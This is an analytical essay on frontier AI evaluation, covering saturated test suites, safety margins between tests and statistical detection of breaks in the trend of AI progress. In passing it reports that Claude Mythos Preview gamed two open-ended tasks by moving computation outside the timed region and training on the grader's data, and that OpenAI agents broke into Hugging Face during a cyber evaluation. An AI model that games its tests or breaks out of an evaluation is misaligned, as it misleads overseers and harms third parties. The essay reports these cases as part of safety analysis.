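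The enlarged suite was still weak at the longest task lengths. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, so the lengths were uncertain. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described the suite as "now nearly saturated". On 8 May, it added a result for an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The website was still using the same suite on 6 October, and its last recorded update was the one from May, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had made longer tasks a priority in January, but they evidently take months to write.

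### Whether a full score is warning enough

Testers may not need to know the size of a jump. If a model gets full marks, they know without further testing that it has outgrown the suite, and they can tighten their safeguards and start writing harder tests. Anyone who reads METR's notice, for instance, knows that the best models have reached the end of its scale.

A test suite can provide this warning only once. The models immediately before Mythos Preview had already passed nearly all the thresholds in Anthropic's research suite, so the suite could provide no further warning when Mythos Preview arrived, although the company describes its jump as larger than those of most earlier releases. A full score is also little help in choosing between degrees of protection. If a framework requires safeguards at one capability level and a halt to development at a higher one, the developer needs a test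 that can distinguish the two levels.

Another advantage of rule-out tests is that they should err on the safe side. If a model passes one, it remains unclear whether the model has the capability, so a cautious developer assumes that it does. Several developers made this assumption about biological weapons in 2025. Anthropic took much the same approach with Mythos Preview. It said it was hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied strong safeguards.

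When its rule-out tests for automated research stopped being informative, the company instead used other evidence to judge that the model was below the threshold. That judgement may well be right, and the company explained it at unusual length. But a rule-out test errs on the side of safety only if the developer responds cautiously when a model passes, and the test can't guarantee that response.

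A model's failure on a rule-out test can be misleading too. On the chip-code task, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with standard scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. That was just below the eight-hour threshold of 200. With an experimental scaffold, it achieved a 427-fold speedup, well above the 40-hour threshold of 300. A tester who used only the standard setup would have ruled out an ability that the model had. Rule-out tests are reliable only if testers have tried hard to get the model's best work, so they take more effort than they appear to.

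### Adding range at the top

Evaluators can avoid a ceiling by using tasks with no maximum score. Anthropic kept such tasks in its report so that it could compare generations of models. In a task to speed up the training of a language model, Opus 4.5 averaged a speedup of 17 times, Opus 4.6 reached 34 times and Mythos Preview 52 times. The company's threshold was four times, so all three models would have passed a pass-or-fail test, and the results would not have shown the differences between them. These tasks are also fairly cheap, because a computer can do most of the scoring.

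The scores are hard to interpret. Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with four to eight hours of skilled work but gives no equivalent for a 52-fold one, so the higher score shows that the model improved but not how much closer it came to replacing a researcher. Scaffolding can also affect a score more than the choice of model does. On the chip-code task, Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, beating Mythos Preview's 399-fold speedup.

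Models can also cheat on tests with open-ended scores. In the training task, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's data and trained on it. The company had not seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded the affected attempts and had people check every top-scoring one, which restored confidence in the scores but made the tests more labor-intensive. The company did not use the results in its formal decision.

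In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) observes that most evaluations use tasks much easier than anything that could cause a catastrophe. These evaluations are reassuring while models fail them, but less useful once models pass. He suggests starting from the dangerous capability and adding "limit evals", the hardest tests of it that a developer could in principle run and use for important decisions. In one such test, an AI model might guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon.

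Limit evals, which are as hard as the harmful act itself, avoid much of the range problem. A model that passes one has reached the level that matters, and exactly how far above that level it is matters less for the decision at hand. Such a test would also serve as a backstop if capabilities advanced quickly.

But a limit eval used alone gives little warning. The item-response curve is symmetrical, so testers learn as little from a model five logits below a task as from one five logits above it. Models five and seven logits below the task would both fail more than 99% of the time, so testers could not tell how fast models were approaching the danger threshold. This resembles the case in which Bova and colleagues put all the testing beyond that threshold.

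Karnofsky proposes designing cheaper tests around the limit eval, so that failing a cheap test is strong evidence that a model would fail the limit eval too. These tests would provide a series of steps up to the danger level. Someone still has to check that failing the cheap tests predicts failing the limit eval for new kinds of model, and the most direct way to check is to run the expensive limit eval itself.

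A trial in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives some idea of the work needed to build a test with headroom. Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published virology task. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Participants averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set the notable level at an average below 1.8, so the trial still had headroom. Anthropic's two automated long-form virology tasks had little left, because Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1, above the notable level of 0.80 on both.

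The trial was easier to run than a true limit eval would be, because the participants were biologists rather than amateurs and only had to write a protocol. The company warns that carrying one out is significantly harder. Even so, the Mythos Preview group alone needed 12 specialists for up to 16 hours each. A result from 12 people can show a large improvement but would often miss a modest one, so a developer who relied only on such trials could measure a wide range of capability, but not precisely.

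## How often to test and how much margin to leave

Even a suite with ample headroom measures a model only when someone runs it. Between runs, developers train their models further, give them better tools and deploy them, so a capability can pass a dangerous level before the next run. Developers can reduce this risk by testing more often, or by leaving a margin between the dangerous level and a lower warning level at which they act.

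### How large the margin must be

The awkward case is a model that scores just under the warning level, because the developer then carries on as before until the next test. The model's true ability may already be higher than its score, by a measurement error e. If ability grows at a rate g and the next test comes after an interval t, ordinary progress adds g × t. A jump may add something more, up to the largest jump J that the developer has decided to allow for. To be sure of testing again before ability reaches the danger level, the developer needs a margin m of at least the sum:

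m ≥ g × t + J + e

The formula works on any scale where steady progress adds the same amount each month. Time horizons grow by doubling, so the terms have to be in doublings and the result converted back into hours.

If the time horizon doubles every four months, faster than the seven-month average for the six years to 2025, a six-month gap between tests allows 1.5 doublings, or about 2.8 times growth. A jump worth five months of progress adds another 1.25 doublings, bringing the total to about 6.7 times. Measurement error can matter as much as either. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, and allowing for an error of that size raises the total to about 15.5 times.

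| Time between tests | Growth only | Growth and a jump | Growth, a jump and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 2.8 times | 6.5 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 4.0 times | 9.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 6.7 times | 15.5 times |
| 12 months | 8.0 times | 19 times | 44 times |

Testing more often reduces only the growth term. A jump can happen between any two tests, however close together, so a developer who tests monthly and allows for a jump needs the same 2.8-fold margin as one who tests every six months and doesn't allow for a jump. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and the bottom row of the table supports that view.

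Wide margins are expensive. If the danger level were 40 hours (a working week), a developer that tested every six months and allowed only for growth would act at about 14 hours. A developer on the same schedule that allowed for all three terms would act at about 2.6 hours. If progress then stayed on trend and the measurements were accurate, the more cautious developer would pay for safeguards for about 16 months before needing them.

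Two of the terms are easy to set too low. The growth rate g is estimated from past models, so it will be too low if growth speeds up. If the doubling time fell to two months just after a test, a six-month gap would allow eightfold growth, which is more than the 6.7-fold margin that covered growth and a jump together. The interval t must also include the time the developer takes to respond. Bova and colleagues' detection lag ends when a test detects the crossing, but someone must still interpret the result and strengthen the safeguards. Allowing one extra month for this raises the margin from 6.7 to 8.

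OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of how long a response can take. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, many jobs involving Astra were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. A developer that kept training during such work would have to include that time in t.

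### What company policies allow for

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR count in which 9 of 12 published safety policies had requirements on how often to run evaluations. Fewer numbers exist for how much margin to leave. The table compares the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, with two later versions, from 2025 and 2026, and with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

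| Policy | What prompts a new assessment | Allowance for growth | Allowance for a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months | Sixfold buffer | None |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of improvements after training | Informal forecast up to the next test | None; surprising advances explicitly excluded |
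| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk report every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | No number | None in advance |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Each deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold | Early work on safeguards if a crossing looks likely | None in advance |

Effective compute is roughly the computation a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in methods. In 2023 Anthropic aimed to set its warning tests a factor of six in effective compute below the levels that concerned it, and to test each time effective compute grew by a factor of four. That left a factor of 1.5 to cover both J and e, but the company also meant this margin to let training continue safely while the tests were running. Even if the whole margin had been available for J and e, a jump worth about 30% of the ordinary gap between tests would have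 used it up.

Still, a trigger based on effective compute has an advantage over a calendar, because the growth term stays the same however fast the company scales up. Anthropic also tracked effective compute through measures such as a model's error in predicting text, so a jump in general performance would have brought the next test forward. But a jump in one dangerous ability might not have, since abilities can appear while that error is falling quite smoothly.

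The sixfold buffer proved hard to establish. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, and it still publishes the findings (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, it had not designed the tests to demonstrate the buffer and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, which amounts to assuming that J was small. It added that it might need quantitative predictions in the future. The revised policy dropped the figure because Anthropic considered the science of evaluations too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

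By 2025 Anthropic's policy required it to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible ways of improving a trained model. Such an advance is one of the things J stands for. Usefully, the policy also allowed for a shorter interval between tests when the margin was small. If a model was just below a threshold, the official responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until stronger safeguards were ready.

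Both companies' current policies deal with a jump mainly after someone has noticed it. Anthropic publishes an additional analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Its three-to-six-month schedule sets how often it publishes reports, not how often tests are run. OpenAI applies its framework to minor updates if they bring unexpectedly large gains. These rules make a late response less likely, but they leave no safety margin. OpenAI's framework may change soon, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would extend it to cover training as well as deployment.

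A margin also has to be measured from a defined danger level. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic left the question of a cyberattack threshold open in 2025 and dropped the category in February 2026, although it still tests for the ability. Google DeepMind has a cyber threshold, but the September 2025 version of its framework defines it by the additional harm a model could be expected to cause. No test measures that harm directly, so the developer has to work out how much of it a given score implies.

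A modest surplus in ability can use up a much larger margin in harm. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm each success causes. As in the 30-step task, small gains compound when every phase of an attack must succeed. If a better AI model raised the chance of success in each of ten phases by 5%, expected harm would rise by 63%. Their inputs are illustrative, so neither Google DeepMind nor anyone else can yet get a value for m from this method.

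### Gains without a new training run

A trained model can become more capable after testing if its developer gives it better tools, writes better prompts, or lets it use more computation on each answer. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says advances in reasoning allow the company to improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A developer who tests only when training ends will miss these gains.

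The experimental scaffold took Claude Opus 4.6 from just below the eight-hour threshold on the chip-code task to above the 40-hour one. If horizons doubled every four months, that fivefold increase would take more than nine months of ordinary progress, nearly twice the five months allowed for in the worked example. This is only one task, and the hours are the company's rough equivalents, so nine months should not be treated as typical. But the result suggests that a five-month allowance may be too low even before a new model arrives.

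Such a gain belongs under e if the scaffold already existed on the day of the test and the testers didn't use it, because they underestimated the model. If someone invented the scaffold after the test, the gain belongs under J, because the model became more capable between tests.

In 2023 Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if it would become so with further work costing less than 1% of its training, which built a small margin into the threshold. The three-month trigger was meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. By 2025 Anthropic was letting six months of such improvements accumulate before testing again, and it used calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. Calendar time is a crude substitute, since six months might bring almost no change or one as large as the new scaffold.

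OpenAI tests models with the best scaffolds it has and treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. It also watches for new techniques and repeats its evaluations as needed. Treating a score as a lower bound is right, but it doesn't show how far the model's true ability exceeds the score, which developers need to know to set the margin.

The problem is worst once a copy of the model is outside the developer's control. Anthropic said in 2025 that it left margin for thieves stealing the model, or customers fine-tuning it, in the months after a test, and that these effects were very difficult to estimate. After a theft, the developer can still learn from later tests what the model has become able to do, but it can no longer add safeguards to the stolen copy, however often it tests.

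### Use inside the company before release

Developers often use a new model themselves before they sell it, and a rule that requires tests before release may not cover this period. In one example of this risk, which METR reported in August 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. OpenAI then paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, until it had restored a more restricted way of running code.

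Anthropic now promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks significantly beyond those of the models it has already analysed. The rule covers risks from sabotage by a misaligned model and from the automation of research. At a minimum, Anthropic will make this determination for any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The 30 days begin when the company makes the determination, which may be some time after employees start using the model, so a capability jump that nobody has recognised does not trigger the deadline.

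OpenAI's testing policy covers agents deployed only inside the company if they substantially extend the frontier of capability. OpenAI may also test a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. This is a sensible use of the growth term, because it moves a test forward when the trend points towards danger, but a jump is by definition a departure from the trend, so these forecasts leave it out.

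Legal rules are beginning to cover internal use too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework applies OpenAI's risk assessments to released models and, in some cases, to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond what the law currently requires.

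### Why more frequent testing may not help

Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. It found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. It also finished its last round of tests under the three-month policy three days late, and says the delay let staff get better results from the model.

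With a four-month doubling time, the formula implies that testing every three months instead of every six reduces the necessary margin by a factor of about 1.7. But if rushing the tests raised the measurement error from 2.3 times to more than about 3.9 times, the developer would need a larger margin than before. No published figures show whether Anthropic's error exceeded that level, though an error that large is possible, given how much one better scaffold improved Opus 4.6's performance.

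Safe testing also takes more computation than it used to. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools, and estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation the models use in those runs. The July break-in happened during an evaluation, so each additional test of a dangerous ability can risk another accident unless the developer has secured the test environment.

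Developers can test a model during training instead of waiting for the final version, but the results may not show what the final model can do. Anthropic explained in 2023 that an unfinished model has not yet had all its fine-tuning, and that its performance may not rise in step with the computation used in training. Testers can fine-tune the model first to get a fairer result, but this takes time and money. They can instead make the tasks easier to compensate, but then they have to guess how much the model will still improve.

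A reasonable compromise is to run simple tests often and more demanding ones when there is a reason to. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment and can order a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study, when it needs more evidence. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed something similar, with harder tests only for models that did well on simple ones. This keeps t, the time between tests, short without rushing every round. However, it works only if the simple tests respond to the jump. A multiple-choice biology test that models have already saturated can't show when expert testing is needed.

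## Detecting a break in the trend of AI progress

A safety margin based on past growth becomes too narrow if growth speeds up, so it matters how soon anyone can detect the change. The usual test for a trend break is whether two straight lines fit the data much better than one.

### Fitting a line with a bend

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out a version of this test for AI, in five steps:

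1. Put all the models on a common scale. The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best explain them, using a curve much like the item-response curve. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so one unit is roughly the distance between those two models.
2. Keep only frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model when they came out.
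3. Plot their scores against their release dates and fit a line with one bend, letting the data choose the date of the bend.
4. Divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it. The result is the slope ratio.
5. Report an acceleration if the ratio exceeds a cut-off, such as 2.

For example, if the best score rose from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 135 in the next, the slope ratio would be 2.5 and the test would detect an acceleration.

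The common scale is needed because single benchmarks can mislead. If four benchmarks saturate within a few months, progress may have sped up, or the four may have been about equally hard. Using only frontier models keeps small, cheap models from lowering the trend line, but it means each slope depends on only a few points.

### How often the test is wrong

Nobody knows the true pace of AI progress, so the researchers tried the method on simulated data, where they set the pace themselves. In a typical simulation, they created 600 imaginary models spread over ten years, gave each one scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and sped up progress from a chosen date. With moderate noise and an acceleration that applied to every model, the test detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations took about as long to detect, which surprised the researchers.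 Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long.

On simulated data with no acceleration, the test gave a false positive in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period covered.

A false-alarm rate that high can mean that most alarms are false if real accelerations are uncommon. Suppose the test is applied to 100 periods, the pace really doubled in 20 of them, and the test detects all 20. At a false-alarm rate of 38%, about 30 of the other 80 periods will also trigger an alarm, so only 40% of the alarms will be real. At the lowest simulated false-alarm rate, 64% would be real, and at the highest, 32%. The researchers recommend the test only as a reason to investigate further, and they call their detection method ad hoc.

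The simulation also had plenty of data, about 60 models a year. The real data set is about as dense, but it covers the whole industry. A single company releases only a few frontier models a year, so if it runs the test on its own models, it should expect to wait longer for an answer or be wrong more often.

### The break of April 2024

On real data from 2023 onwards, the test put the bend in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, a ratio of 1.95. This is just under the cut-off of 2, so by its own rule *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did not detect an acceleration. The cut-off has no special significance, so the small shortfall hardly matters. The false-alarm rate is a better reason for caution, because a test that so often detects acceleration in steady data can't establish a change of pace alone. The ratio also depends on how far back the data go. Adding the sparser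 results from before 2023 lowered it to about 1.7 and moved the bend to mid-2024.

METR's time horizon, which is measured on a different set of tasks, gives some support. In 2025 METR's researchers identified a possible fall in its doubling time from seven months to four during 2024, a ratio of 1.75. METR's revised estimates of January 2026 put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The long-run figure is 1.5 times the figure since 2023 and 2.2 times the figure since 2024. Both ratios understate any acceleration, because the whole series includes the recent fast years. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the 89-day pace, so the correction makes little difference.

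The two measures aren't independent, since they use many of the same models. The faster pace lasted, which favours a real trend break. On Epoch AI's public index, which uses the same method with different units, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, in data up to December 2025. As of September 2026, it had been rising at about 14 points a year for two years. After a one-off gain, progress would have returned to the old pace by then.

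### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic used the slope ratio for a higher-stakes decision. Its threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so it checked whether Claude Mythos Preview showed one. The company used its own version of the ECI and included only those of its own models that advanced its frontier, each in its best-scoring configuration. It tried a bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, rather than fitting the bend's location to the data.

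The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Progress speeds up from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 if the bend is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Opus 4.6. The slope before the bend is about the same in both cases, so nearly all the difference in the ratio comes from the slope after it. Only 61 days separate the announcements of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the slope between them depends heavily on the announcement dates. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later, that slope would have been about half as steep.

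Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio changed much. It also refitted the scores 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, which gave Mythos Preview wide error bars. Finally, it ran a backtest, a check on past data that uses only what was known at each past date. This is sensible because the newest model might always look like a break on release and settle into the trend later. Anthropic explains the backtest's purpose but gives no figures from it, so outsiders can't tell how often earlier Claude models would also have looked like breaks.

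The choice of benchmarks is Anthropic's greatest source of uncertainty. A different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker, and the random refits do not capture this because they all draw on the same collection. Overall, Anthropic judges that the trend did bend upwards, by an amount that varies significantly with the data and the method.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, whose score was close to the old trend. The system card for Opus 4.7 fits a line to eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line and Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above it. By the AI Impacts measure, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead (5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years) and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

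Opus 4.7's result shows that whatever raised Mythos Preview's score did not raise the score of every new Claude model. The result is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview has sped up research at Anthropic, since nine days is too short for a speedup to show in a finished model. Opus 4.7 also has no effect on the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and so did not advance the frontier. A drawback of the method is that the ratio can stay the same even when new models return to the old trend. If every later Claude model had fallen exactly on the old line, none would have overtaken Mythos Preview until about September 2026, and the slope ratio would not have changed all summer.

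### Why one new point cannot settle it

As on the imaginary scale, a one-off gain and a lasting change of slope look alike at first, and a real surplus may contain some of each. If the slope changed at a time τ before the model came out, then

surplus = one-off gain + (change in slope × τ)

One equation cannot determine both the one-off gain and the change in slope. Mythos Preview's surplus is 5.8 points, and if any change in slope began with Opus 4.6, τ is 61 days, or 0.167 years. The whole surplus could be a one-off gain, or it could equally come from a slope increase of 34.7 points a year, which would raise the pace from 13.6 to about 48 points a year.

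The two explanations soon lead to very different scores. Mythos Preview stands at about 161 on the company's scale, so the next frontier models should score roughly as follows:

| Time after Mythos Preview | One-off gain | Lasting change of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 164 | 173 |
| 6 months | 168 | 185 |
| 12 months | 175 | 209 |

One frontier model released three months later would help distinguish the two explanations, provided that its error bars were much narrower than the nine-point gap. With realistic noise, and since both explanations could be partly true, it would take several models.

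Progress can also speed up for a while without either a sudden gain or a lasting change. Suppose each research breakthrough adds its benefit along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the method matures:

benefit at time t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−s(t − m)))

Here K is the total benefit, s is the steepness and m is the midpoint. If each breakthrough eventually adds 15 points, with a steepness of 8 per year and midpoints one year apart, long-run progress averages 15 points a year, but the pace at any moment swings between about 4 and 30 points a year. Comparing the steepest stretch with the long-run average would give a slope ratio of 2, even though the process had not changed. Telling such a wave from a trend break requires waiting to see whether the pace falls again, which takes about six months in this example.

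### What later models suggest

Epoch AI's public index offers a rough check on the more dramatic reading of Mythos Preview. The best score on the index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a gain of 17 points in 13 months. If progress across the whole field had sped up 3.6-fold when Mythos Preview appeared, as in the worked example, the best score would have risen about 20 points between April and September alone. So a lasting change of that size did not spread across the industry. The check is less able to rule out a smaller change, and it can't rule out a change at Anthropic alone, because the index tracks the best model from any company.

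Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and compares new models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The gap between the two models became clear only when newer and harder benchmarks appeared. Some sceptics had argued that the models were about equal, but some of the tests they relied on used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others were nearly saturated.

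Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known software weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding weaknesses. The startup AISLE claims that some small, openly available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. In curl, a code library that people had already audited heavily with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The surplus is therefore in exploit development, and a broader claim about "cyber capability" would overstate it.

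Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June and described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. On one test of complete attacks, it succeeded 36.7% of the time, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Two months is a short interval, but this looks more like ordinary progress from a higher level than another leap. Given this, the Opus 4.7 results and the public index, a largely one-off gain is the more likely explanation for Mythos Preview's jump. The best test would be comparable scores for later Claude models on Anthropic's own index.

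### A test that allows for searching

Statisticians know that trying many dates for the bend in a two-piece fit will usually turn up one that seems to fit, even in steady data. A Chow test compares one line with two split at a given date, and a Chow scan repeats the comparison at many dates and adjusts for having tried so many.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used such a scan in *TasteVal* to study how well models design machine-learning experiments and learn from the results. They gave models eight research problems, with a separate AI agent writing all the code, and recruited 24 human experts to attempt the same problems. A model's compute multiplier is the computation the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computation the model needed. If the expert used 20 hours of chip time and the model used 10, the multiplier is 2.

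At each model's release date, the scan fits separate lines to the models before and after, and calculates

F = ((E₁ − E₂) ÷ 2) ÷ (E₂ ÷ (n − 4))

E₁ is the squared error with one line, E₂ is the squared error with two, and n is the number of models. The second line adds two parameters and will always reduce the error somewhat, so F measures whether the reduction is large enough to justify them. For the 17 frontier models in the study, one line left 18% of the variation unexplained and two lines left 4%. That gives an F of about 23. The published value is 26.5, and rounding in the percentages can account for the difference.

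Jaffe and Sherburn took the date with the largest F as the candidate break. To find out how large F can get by chance, they built 3,000 artificial series with no break and ran the whole scan on each. Fewer than one in a thousand produced an F as large as the one from the real data. The break fell on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Before then, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, and afterwards every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0).

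The same runs show why the test should account for the search over dates. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how good each model's final result was, regardless of how much computation it took. The largest F for this measure was 7.2, again on 11 December. If they had chosen that date in advance, standard tables would put the chance of an F this large without a break at less than 1%. Because they had searched for the date, the chance was 12%, and they concluded that there was no significant break. Final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

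In a single set of runs, recent models reach an expert's result much faster than their predecessors did, which is a sharp break from the earlier trend, but the quality of their final results has improved at the same pace as before. Anyone who reports a trend break therefore needs to specify which measure of progress they mean.

The scan also detects a break more reliably than it dates one. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, the break fell on 11 December in only 48% of the samples, and in most of the others it fell at a nearby release. The date of the April 2024 break may be uncertain too. Every model that pushed the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but the estimated break came several months before these models. Either something other than reasoning models started the acceleration, or the estimated date is a little early.

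The scan requires at least three models on each side of a break. Under that rule, nobody could have placed a break at Opus 4.6 when Mythos Preview came out, and the ratio of 4.3 would never have appeared. The rule keeps analysts from reading too much into one model, but it makes the test slow. If a company releases a frontier model every three months, the scan might take most of a year to confirm a change.

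### A rule with a fixed baseline

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that needs no search and can give an answer on a single model. An auditor first fixes a baseline rate, r₀, from a past period such as 2024. When a company releases a new frontier model, the auditor compares it with an earlier one from the same company that is at least three months older:

r = (new score − earlier score) ÷ time between the releases

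The model crosses the threshold if r is at least five times r₀. The figures come from OpenAI's framework, which refers to progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Three months at that pace would yield one extra year of ordinary progress, as would a full year at double the pace, which is Anthropic's threshold.

The baseline has to stay fixed because a moving one can hide a steady acceleration. If yearly progress went from 10 points to 20, 40 and then 80, comparing each year with the previous one would always give a ratio of 2, below the threshold of 5. Comparing each year with the first gives ratios of 2, 4 and 8, and the last exceeds the threshold.

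For Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues read the scores off Anthropic's chart. Opus 4.6 was too recent to serve as the earlier model, so they used Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days before Mythos Preview and scored 145. Mythos Preview scored 161, a rise equivalent to 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4, well short of 5 times. Even a comparison with Opus 4.6, which the rule doesn't allow, gives a ratio of only 3.29.

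The threshold is very high. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to meet it, 14 points more than it got. A slope ratio of 1.95, like that of April 2024, would fall far short. Even a fall in doubling time from 14 months to 3, as in *TasteVal*, would just miss, with a ratio of 4.7. Anterola and colleagues intend the rule as a minimum that every company could accept. It suits that purpose because it should seldom raise a false alarm, but it would be a poor early warning.

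The threshold also depends heavily on the baseline period. On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, five times the pace of progress before April 2024 is about 1.8 units a year, and five times the pace after it is about 3.4. A company that could choose its own baseline could nearly double the pace it was allowed.

### Finding the cause

All of these tests use only scores and dates, so they can't identify what caused a break. The cause might be more computation, a better training method, help from AI in research, or a change in what people measured or how hard they tried.

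A sudden rise in a measure of AI progress can reflect greater effort as well as greater ability. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious software vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to that programme, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on looking. The break in the trend is obvious, but it remains unclear how much of it came from the model.

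Anthropic faced the same question about its own trend, and it gives four reasons for denying that AI had doubled the pace of its research. The most direct is that it traced the gains it could identify to particular advances by human researchers. The people involved said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. This evidence would be nearly conclusive if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, although it gave some external reviewers more information.

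The company also argues that the bend in the slope can't show what Mythos Preview itself will contribute to research, because any AI help in building that model came from earlier models. That is correct, but earlier models may still have caused the bend. And if Mythos Preview does speed up research, the evidence will appear only in its successors.

Anthropic also argues that the productivity gains from Mythos Preview sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. But testing promising ideas also takes computation, and Anthropic believes that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times that productivity gain. If the pace equals productivity raised to a power *a*, and a 40-fold gain is needed to double it, then *a* is about 0.19 and a fourfold gain speeds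 up progress by a factor of only 1.3. If *a* were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on an estimate of *a* that it does not publish, and on staff judging their own productivity correctly.

Several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself turned out to be overstated when Anthropic investigated them. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it followed up only on positive claims. This approach would have missed smaller contributions that nobody thought to report.

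Together these reasons make it fairly likely that people, not AI, caused most of the bend, but the case depends heavily on evidence that only the company and a few reviewers have seen. Anterola and colleagues suggest checks that an auditor could make with better data. If scores on tests of AI research ability had also started rising faster, that would point towards automation. If a company had sharply increased the computation it used for training and experiments at the same time, that would point towards spending.

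They also argue that faster progress may call for additional safety measures whatever its cause, because the other risks from AI would grow faster too. This is right for a developer choosing a testing interval, whose margin has to cover the new growth rate whether people or machines produced it. The cause matters more for what happens afterwards, because a larger budget can raise the pace only while the money lasts, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could make the next acceleration larger than the last.

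## Rare events that a finite test does not show

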